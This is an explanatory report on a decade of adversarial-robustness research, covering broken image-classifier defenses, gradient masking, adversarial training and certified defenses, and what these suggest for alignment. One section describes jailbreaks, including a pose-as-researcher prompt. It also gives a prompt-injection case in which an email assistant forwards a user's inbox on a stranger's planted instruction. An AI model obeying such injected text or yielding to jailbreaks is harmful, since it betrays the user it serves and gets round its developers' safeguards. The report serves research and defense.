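# What a Decade of Unsolved Adversarial Robustness Teaches About Choosing Alignment Problems

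## What is adversarial robustness, and why does alignment research look to it?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as intended when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. Modern research on it began in 2013, when two groups of researchers showed that they could make an accurate model give a wrong answer by deliberately altering an input it had handled correctly. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. In photographs, the alteration was often too faint for a person to see. Researchers have since written thousands of papers on the problem, but others have broken most of the proposed defenses, and the original image problem is still open. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, are now interested in this record because their own problem looks similar in some worrying ways.

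### Classifiers, loss and gradients

Most of the early work was on classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A computer stores the photograph as a row of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel, so a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier combines these with a second set of numbers, its weights, to compute a score for every label, and returns the label with the highest score.

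Developers find the weights through training rather than setting them by hand. They start from arbitrary values and run the model on examples whose labels they know. For each example they compute the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the right label high confidence and large when the model is confidently wrong. Then they compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if they changed each weight slightly. They move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times.

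Models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of fresh test inputs they get right. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out that developers who use this measure normally assume that test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. That assumption rules out a person who picks inputs because the model handles them badly.

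Such a person can use the same tool as the developers, the gradient of the loss. They keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input instead, to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

### The discoveries of 2013

Spammers had been disguising words to get past filters for years, and researchers had already studied how to evade simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended the idea to a much wider range of models, including neural networks. Its main test was against a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Deleting material from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding material is easy, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts. It chose which ones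 to raise by following the gradient toward a lower "malicious" score. Against a linear detector, which adds up weighted counts, five to ten extra keywords were almost always enough to evade detection. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not see the detector and had to train an imitation of it on 100 files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label for an image and searched for the smallest change to the image that would make a network give that label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One of the networks was AlexNet, whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom. They got it to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

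They also found that images altered to fool one network could fool another. They split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Digits altered to fool one network, with the alteration somewhat magnified, fooled a network trained on the other half up to 50% of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes build the attack on a substitute model, without access to the real one.

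### The attacker's problem as a formula

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write the attacker's task in one line:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is its correct label, and *θ* stands for the model's weights, which the attacker cannot change. The alteration *δ* has one number for each number in the input, and *Δ* is the set of alterations the attacker may use. The "max" means choosing the alteration in *Δ* that makes the loss as large as possible.

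The set *Δ* contains every change the attacker is allowed to make. In the small-perturbation problem, which became the standard image task, these are the changes that move no pixel value by more than a small fixed amount, *ε*. A common choice for *ε* is 8/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by up to eight steps.

This problem is usually infeasible to solve exactly for a neural network, so attackers approximate the solution. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has moved more than *ε* from its original value back to that limit, then repeats with a new gradient.

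*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for why such small changes have such large effects. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The attacker raises every input whose weight is negative and lowers every input whose weight is positive, each by the full *ε*. Each change lowers the total, so with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the total falls by *ε* × *m* × *n*.

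The small picture above has 3,072 inputs. If each weight has a size of 0.05 and *ε* is 8/255, or about 0.031, altering one input moves the total by only about 0.0016. Altering all of them to reduce the score lowers the total by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If the clean picture scored +2, the altered one scores −2.8. Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the model's confidence in "cat" falls from 88% to about 6%, even though no single input has changed visibly.

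Random changes of the same size would do almost no harm, because about half would raise the total and half would lower it. Their typical combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which here gives about 0.09, roughly a fiftieth of the attacker's effect.

The effect is just as large in practice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this kind of attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a larger *ε* of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits. The explanation is exact for linear models but was a hypothesis for deep networks. The researchers argued that designers build deep networks to behave in a nearly linear way because that makes them easier to train. Their one-step attack, which takes little compute, also succeeded on these networks, and this supported the hypothesis.

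### Average case and worst case

A model can be accurate on average and still fail when an adversary chooses its inputs. Szegedy and colleagues tested digit classifiers that made errors on about 2% of clean test images. These classifiers had an error rate between 2.2% and 2.6% when random noise was added, and 100% under adversarial changes of about the same overall size. In another comparison, they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got half of them right.

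A tester measures average-case behavior by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and taking the mean. Worst-case behavior is what happens on the most damaging input anyone could supply, and sampling is a poor way to find that input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly conclude that the system is sound. Someone who searches for failures deliberately may find one quickly.

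Attacks are also worth studying where no attacker is likely, because if a capable opponent who can see everything about a system cannot make it fail, chance alone probably will not either.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on examples from the training source without specifically addressing the worst case, so Mądry and colleagues conclude that the resulting models' vulnerability is unsurprising. The obvious fix is to include the attacker in the training objective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) does this through adversarial training, in which an inner step finds the alteration to an input that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. Training has to recompute the attacks as the model changes, because each attack is tailored to the weights it was computed against.

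### What a claim of robustness has to specify

No model can withstand an attacker who may do anything. If someone paints over a stop sign and writes "yield" on it, a model that answers "yield" is correct. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue, a defense is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

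The strictest common assumption about an attacker's knowledge is the white-box attack, in which the attacker can see the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Assuming white-box access follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public, except for a key that its owner can easily replace.

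Beyond having access, an adaptive attacker studies the particular defense and designs the attack to beat it. Early work by Biggio and colleagues shows why this matters. Their plain gradient attack made little headway against neural networks because the networks' scores were so flat in places that the gradient gave the attack no direction. The attack succeeded after the researchers added a term that pulled each malicious file toward the look of typical harmless ones, which showed that the first attempt had failed because the attack was weak, not because the networks were secure.

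The standard score for a defended classifier is robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still gets right under the strongest attack anyone has tried. In Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's experiments, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, although the same kind of network got about 99% of clean digits right. Its robust accuracy was at most 10.6%, because a better attack could lower the score further.

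### From fooled classifiers to alignment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers still know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that much current work therefore relies on a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This report uses the simpler definition. It is close to the definition of robustness, which adds that the system should behave as intended even when an opponent interferes or, at least, when conditions are unfavorable by chance.

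A chatbot that behaves as intended refuses certain requests. Developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples and human ratings, so that it answers ordinary questions but declines to help with things like building a bomb. The model refuses when asked plainly, but users soon found that they could get around this by asking differently. Some early users of ChatGPT told it that they were researchers studying harmful language and needed test cases of what a model should not say. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

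The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Suppose an assistant reads and answers a user's email, and a stranger sends a message containing instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The assistant receives the stranger's text together with the user's request, and follows the stranger's instructions.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, connected these failures to the older research. A model that refuses harmful requests has in effect learned to sort requests into harmful and harmless, much as an image classifier sorts pictures. Rewording a request for bomb instructions doesn't make it harmless, just as faintly altering a picture of a cat doesn't make it a picture of something else, yet the model now puts the request in the wrong group. In both cases the developers improved behavior on the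 kinds of input they had thought of, and the attacker searched for others.

Their experiments also show that weak attacks can falsely reassure a tester. The researchers ran two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers had trained it to avoid toxic output. The better one got the attacker's intended result in only 8% of attempts, a measure called the attack success rate. The researchers then built test cases in which they knew that a successful attack existed, and the automated attacks failed to find it, so the low rate was no evidence that the chatbot was safe. With models that accept images as well as text, they could easily make the model produce the harmful text by altering the image.

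Jailbreaking a language model differs in some ways from fooling an image classifier. A jailbreaker can write whatever works, without keeping the change small or hidden. Success is also hard to define. An image classifier is wrong when its label differs from the correct one, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether a text contains usable bomb instructions. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who has broken many published defenses, made this point to alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He thought the differences mostly make their task harder, but allowed that text might be easier to defend because it gives an attacker far fewer possible inputs than an image does.

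Developers have made it much harder to get around the safeguards of leading AI systems. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that experts and automated attacks can still do so consistently, and that one large competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 of these systems. The extra effort required may be enough to deter casual attackers, but it is worth less if, as some alignment researchers believe, a single failure of a sufficiently capable system could be catastrophic.

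Image researchers could state their problem in one line and test it automatically, yet they have not solved it after more than a decade and almost 10,000 papers. They may have chosen the wrong problem, judged their solutions too leniently, or neglected protections outside the model that would have done more good. Alignment researchers have a less precise problem and possibly less time, so knowing which explanation is right would help them decide what to work on.

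## Why did most published defenses for image classifiers fail?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argued that defenses for image classifiers should be easy to test because a tester can follow the gradient to a model's errors, whereas ordinary software has no equivalent guide to its bugs. He said he could tell within two days whether such a defense worked. Yet researchers kept publishing defenses that did not work. These often failed because they made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool.

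The literature is too large for anyone to have checked all of it. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda continues the list with an automatic classifier and had added 2,806 papers by September 2026, some on related subjects such as jailbreaks. Only a fraction of these papers propose defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched ten years of papers automatically and found 1,652 that seemed to do so, though they expected many false positives.

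They also counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. The claim that most defenses failed therefore rests on a few dozen cases that specialists examined closely. Nobody has examined most of the others as closely, and dozens of them are variants of adversarial training, the main approach that has held up. Still, the specialists broke nearly every defense they examined. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues, some of whom had designed well-known defenses, wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

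### Defensive distillation

The first defense to attract wide confidence was defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It changes the last step of a classifier, where the model converts its scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score for label *i*, the probability of that label is

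$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number *T*, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between scores and so makes the probabilities more even.

The designer trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% "seven" and 40% "one". The designer then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 for use. Papernot and colleagues hoped that the second network would respond more smoothly to small changes in its input.

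The defense appeared to work. It cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories. The networks lost almost no accuracy on clean images. Their gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the designers took as a sign that the networks had become less sensitive to small changes in the input.

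The tiny gradients had a duller explanation. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the network's scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the temperature returns to 1, these inflated scores are no longer divided. If the correct label would normally score 5 points above its closest rival, the rival's probability would be about 0.7%. With the inflated scores, the lead is 500 points and the rival's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that these programs use cannot represent anything so small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient becomes zero for the same reason, so an attack that relies on it cannot determine how to change the image.

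Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the attack by dividing the scores by *T* again before computing the gradient, along with two smaller changes. Against a distilled network, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

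In the same month, July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defense also withstood the one-step gradient attack described in the previous section, an existing attack that nobody had designed with distillation in mind. In August, a longer paper by Carlini and Wagner, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks, each of which succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. It also explained the original results by showing that, as the temperature rose from 1 to 100, the old attack failed more often but the size of the change needed to fool the network stayed the same. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the defense's designers accepted that attackers could evade it and proposed a modified version.

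### Ten detectors

Some researchers decided that labeling altered images correctly was too hard and tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against white-box attacks tailored to the detector, five added no protection and three added a little. The other two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

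Two of the detectors used a network trained to recognize altered images. On images of digits, they caught about 98% of the alterations made by an attacker unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together, searching for images that the classifier would get wrong and the detector would pass. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. On color photographs, the detectors did poorly even before this attack, rejecting 40% of unaltered pictures in order to catch 70% of altered ones.

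The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They traced this failure to their choice of loss function, replaced it with one that rewarded fooling many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force them to make changes to photographs about five times larger than before, but people still could not see them. If the detector's designers had tested only the first attack, they would have had a respectable result to publish.

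### Gradient masking in its three forms

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking, which denies an attacker useful gradients but does not remove the model's errors. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

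Masking took three forms. The first is *shattered* gradients, where part of the defense, such as rounding, has no usable slope. For example, a toy classifier might score a two-pixel image as 10 times the first pixel, minus 10 times the second, minus 1, and label it "cat" if the score is positive. The defense rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification to try to erase small alterations. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03.

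| Pixels | After rounding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.560 and 0.440 (original) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 − 4 − 1 = +1 | cat |
| 0.559 and 0.441 (each moved by 0.001) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 − 4 − 1 = +1 | cat |
| 0.540 and 0.460 (each moved by 0.02) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 | dog |

A very small change doesn't affect the score because the pixels round to the same values, so the gradient is exactly zero. Projected gradient descent therefore never leaves the starting point, and a tester would record a failed attack. Yet the third row shows a successful attack well within the attacker's limit.

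Athalye and colleagues solve this problem with a smooth stand-in for the rounding step. The attacker runs the real defense, rounding included, to get the score, but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. In the example, the gradient becomes +10 for the first pixel and −10 for the second, so the attacker lowers the first and raises the second, which leads to the third row. The gradient is slightly wrong because rounding does change its input, so the attack may take more steps. It works as long as the stand-in roughly resembles the step it replaces.

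*Random* gradients come from defenses that make a random choice each time they run. One of the ICLR defenses resized every picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. An attacker who computes a gradient for one size and position learns how to fool the model at that size and position, and the alteration may fail at the next. The answer is to average over the randomness:

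$$\text{gradient} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

Each *r*ᵢ is one random draw, and *L* is the attacker's loss for that draw. Changes that work for only one draw tend to cancel out, leaving a direction that works for most draws. Ten draws per step were enough against another random defense in the group, which switched off parts of the network.

*Vanishing* or *exploding* gradients occur when a defense passes the image through a long series of computations. The gradient is roughly a product with one factor per stage. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither helps an attacker choose the next step. PixelDefend, an ICLR defense, had this problem because it used a second neural network to "purify" each image pixel by pixel before classification. An attacker can replace the whole series with a stand-in, or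 search only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged.

The table gives four of the defenses, with their accuracy under the strongest attack their designers reported and under the new attacks.

| Defense | What it does | Form of masking | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | shattered | 50% | 0% |
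| Input transformations | compresses the picture or rebuilds it from pieces of clean ones | shattered and random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the picture's size and position | random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | purifies the picture with a second network | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

"Thermometer Encoding" also combined its defense with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had masked the gradients and weakened the attacks used in training, so the model became less robust than it would have been without the encoding.

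The two papers that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not overturn their claims.

### Thirteen defenses tested with adaptive attacks

After these results, researchers changed how they tested defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reported every result. All thirteen lost substantial accuracy, and most ended up no more robust than the baseline model they were supposed to improve on.

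Tramèr and colleagues broke published defenses with methods already in the literature, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They called the problem "methodological rather than technical". Many designers had tested their defenses with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, but hadn't adapted it to the new one. Carlini and Wagner had tailored their attacks to particular weaknesses, so running a copy against a defense with a different weakness amounts to using a fixed attack.

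Gradient masking accounted for only part of the failures. Several designers had set up their attacks to maximize a loss that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could end on an image the model still classified correctly. One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, still relied openly on masking to stop gradient attacks. In each layer, it kept only the *k* largest values and set the rest to zero, so a slight change to the input altered which values survived and made the output change abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues got around it partly by using attacks that need no gradient from the model.

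They said only that the published tests did not support the claims made for the thirteen defenses, not that the ideas behind them were worthless. They also sent their results to the designers of every defense. One group did not respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Sabre and the minus sign

By 2024, designers of defenses could draw on years of advice and several standard attack programs. That year the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, accepted Sabre, a defense that filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre and 29% of the time against the previous best defense.

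Some of the published numbers could not have come from a sound test. In one experiment, the Sabre defense kept about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half of the full brightness range. That is enough to turn any picture into a uniform gray square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy was higher under attack (95.68%) than without one (83.57%). In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 screenshots of these results and a checklist for evaluating defenses, and it identified both problems.

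Four releases of Sabre's code followed, and each was broken. In the original release, the test program replaced the filter's gradient with a stand-in, although the filter already had a usable gradient. Such stand-ins are usually used to defeat gradient masking, but here the stand-in caused it. Carlini removed it by editing one line and could then reduce accuracy to 0%.

The designers then added a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned, smoothed to preserve the gradient. A bug made that gradient point away from successful attacks almost everywhere. This version did need a stand-in, and when Carlini put one back, the attack again succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a model he had trained himself because the designers had not supplied one. The third release included the designers' own model and rounded inputs without smoothing. The gradient was therefore exactly zero, as in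 the two-pixel example, and Sabre appeared to be 90% accurate under attack. When Carlini switched the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples and on again for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%.

The fourth release had no rounding, and the designers' attack now *raised* accuracy to 100%. Carlini reasoned that if stepping in one direction made the model more accurate, stepping in the other might make it less so. He put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. When he demonstrated this change in his talk, accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 5%. The minus sign broke the designers' fourth release. A one-line change had already broken the published version, though the talk gives the impression that the minus sign did.

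Sabre's designers defended their evaluation. They said their filter also removes natural noise, and filters more strongly when there is more noise, which could explain the higher accuracy under attack. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and they considered designing a new attack outside the scope of the paper. Carlini replied that their paper had not followed the term's standard meaning, and that hundreds of published defenses already resist a fixed set of attacks.

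Sabre was an unusually bad case, but masking continued to mislead people about other defenses. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking in a defense that combines a network's internal judgments of an image at several noisy resolutions. They cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) showed that masking can occur even in a model that is smooth throughout, without rounding or anything else that obviously destroys a gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists masking as an unsolved evaluation problem. In one of its recent examples, software for cleaning images with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, computed the gradients incorrectly.

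### Why the authors missed the flaws

The papers show that designers most often tested their defenses against attacks that weren't built to beat them. Distillation was initially tested against one such attack. A defense that randomly switched off parts of a network was tested only with a single step along a single random gradient. Other designers considered a stronger attack but dismissed it. The paper on random resizing called attacking over many random choices "computationally impossible", and PixelDefend ruled out attacking the whole system because the system's gradients vanished and the computation was expensive. Athalye and colleagues carried out both attacks.

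Designers also overlooked warning signs in their own results. An attacker who can see the model's weights should do at least as well as one who can't, because they can ignore the extra information. Yet thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against the designers' white-box attack, which used the weights, and only 67% against images altered to fool a different model. Other warning signs include a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or an attack that does no better when it is allowed to change the image more. All of these signs suggest that the attack got stuck, but a designer who expects the defense to work can read the same results as evidence that it does.

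Even a careful designer has a harder job than an attacker, because the designer has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs to find only one that does. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomized detector failed, but they kept looking because they suspected that the attack was at fault. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers had not taught others to do this, because those papers presented the final successful attack and left out the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to it. If they are right, this would explain why so many designers copied old attacks in good faith.

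The other common explanation is incentives. Designers have a positive result to publish only if their own attacks on the defense fail. Other researchers have little reason to publish a break of a single defense, because Carlini and colleagues report in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically do not count it as a research contribution. Papers on attacks therefore tend to break eight, ten or thirteen defenses at once, and a flawed defense can go unrefuted until someone collects enough others to make a paper. Checking defenses was also laborious. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors from 2017, even after writing to the designers. Code was easier to get by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues could obtain it for all thirteen defenses they examined, but available code can still be hard to run. The *AutoAdvExBench* team started with 211 defense papers that had public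 code and got 46 of them working.

These incentives may have changed what designers did, but that is conjecture. Carlini writes that reviewers are drawn to bold claims and would rather accept near-perfect robustness than a marginal gain. This is an experienced participant's impression, and none of these papers has data on what reviewers prefer or why designers stopped testing. Some cases also don't fit this explanation. One of the nine ICLR papers reported only 16% accuracy because it tested its defense properly with a strong attack, and the conference still accepted it. Most of the designers in the 2020 study had at least tried to break their own work.

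People who break defenses also have a stake in the result. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation had a bug that made the alterations ten times larger than the defense allowed, so their attack looked stronger than it was. They fixed the bug in a later version, which also added results from a second team.

The same mistake has since appeared in research on privacy, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training images from the model itself. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that designers had built defenses that alter the gradients these attacks depend on and then tested them with fixed attacks, even though the warnings about gradient masking were by then a decade old. Some of the apparent privacy disappeared once the attacks were adapted.

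## What did a decade of work on image classifiers achieve?

Two approaches have held up against people trying to break them. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, though nobody can prove how much harder. Certified defenses provide a proof, but only for small changes to the image, and they reduce accuracy considerably. Researchers raised the best robust accuracy on the standard image benchmark from 44% in 2018 to 74% in 2024, mostly through adversarial training. As of April 2026, the top score on the public leaderboard had not risen further.

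### Adversarial training

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over images *x* and their labels *y*, and the outer "min" means choosing the weights *θ* that make this average as low as possible.

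In each training step of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the program took a batch of labeled photographs and shifted every pixel value by a random amount within the limit of 8 brightness levels. It then ran seven steps of projected gradient descent, moving each value by 2 at each step. For example, a value of 100 that the random shift had changed to 103 might go to 105, then 107, then 109, which the limit would cut to 108. The program then computed the gradient with respect to the weights, using the altered photographs and their correct labels, and adjusted the weights to lower the loss.

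This last adjustment may not help, because changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, the adjustment does help if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true worst case. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

The researchers also checked whether a longer search would find much worse alterations. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many different alterations with almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, and for this model the conjecture has held up well. The model got 45.8% of attacked photographs right in their own strongest test and 44.04% in the much stronger standard test that came later, described below.

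Making the networks robust reduced their accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. It also required bigger networks, since small ones trained against the strong attack gave every picture the same label. Training against a one-step attack, which needs less computation, produced networks that resisted that attack but had no robustness against the seven-step one.

### Certified defenses

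A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to an image up to a certain size will alter the model's answer. Randomized smoothing was the first such method to work on large photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method wraps around any existing classifier. It makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the winning label gets a share *p*_A of the votes and the runner-up gets *p*_B. Then no alteration smaller than *R* can change the winner, where

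$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the vote into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises *R* to 1.16.

A small change to the picture shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so only a limited share of the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that would lose the most votes from such a shift, and *R* is the distance at which even that classifier would lose its majority. The proof therefore requires no assumptions about how the network works.

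The distance here is not the per-pixel limit of the small-perturbation problem. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 can change a single value by the full range, or a thousand values by 8 steps each. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Certified distance | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
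|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Changing every value in such a photograph by 8 steps moves it a distance of about 12, so even the last row covers only a small part of what the per-pixel limit would allow. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because nobody can compute the vote shares exactly and the method estimates them by sampling, which is slow. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) measured how much computation an existing method needs by certifying a single ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies.

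Researchers have since improved the accuracy by using a diffusion model to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reported the best certified results yet with this method on three datasets, including ImageNet. Unlike the accuracy reported for most defenses, certified accuracy can't fall when someone finds a better attack of the same size.

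### A common test and a leaderboard

Most designers don't offer a proof, so other researchers needed a test that a designer could not weaken by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail.

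Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stopped improving. One uses the usual training loss. The other uses a loss that inflated scores, the flaw behind defensive distillation, cannot flatten:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\frac{z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{best rival}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

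The *z*'s are the model's scores, and the denominator is the highest score minus the third-highest. If the correct label scores 10 and its rivals score 5 and 0, the loss is −5/10, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. The third attack searches for the nearest picture that the model gets wrong. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient and can get past masking.

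Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version that used slightly more compute, they measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported in every case but one, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

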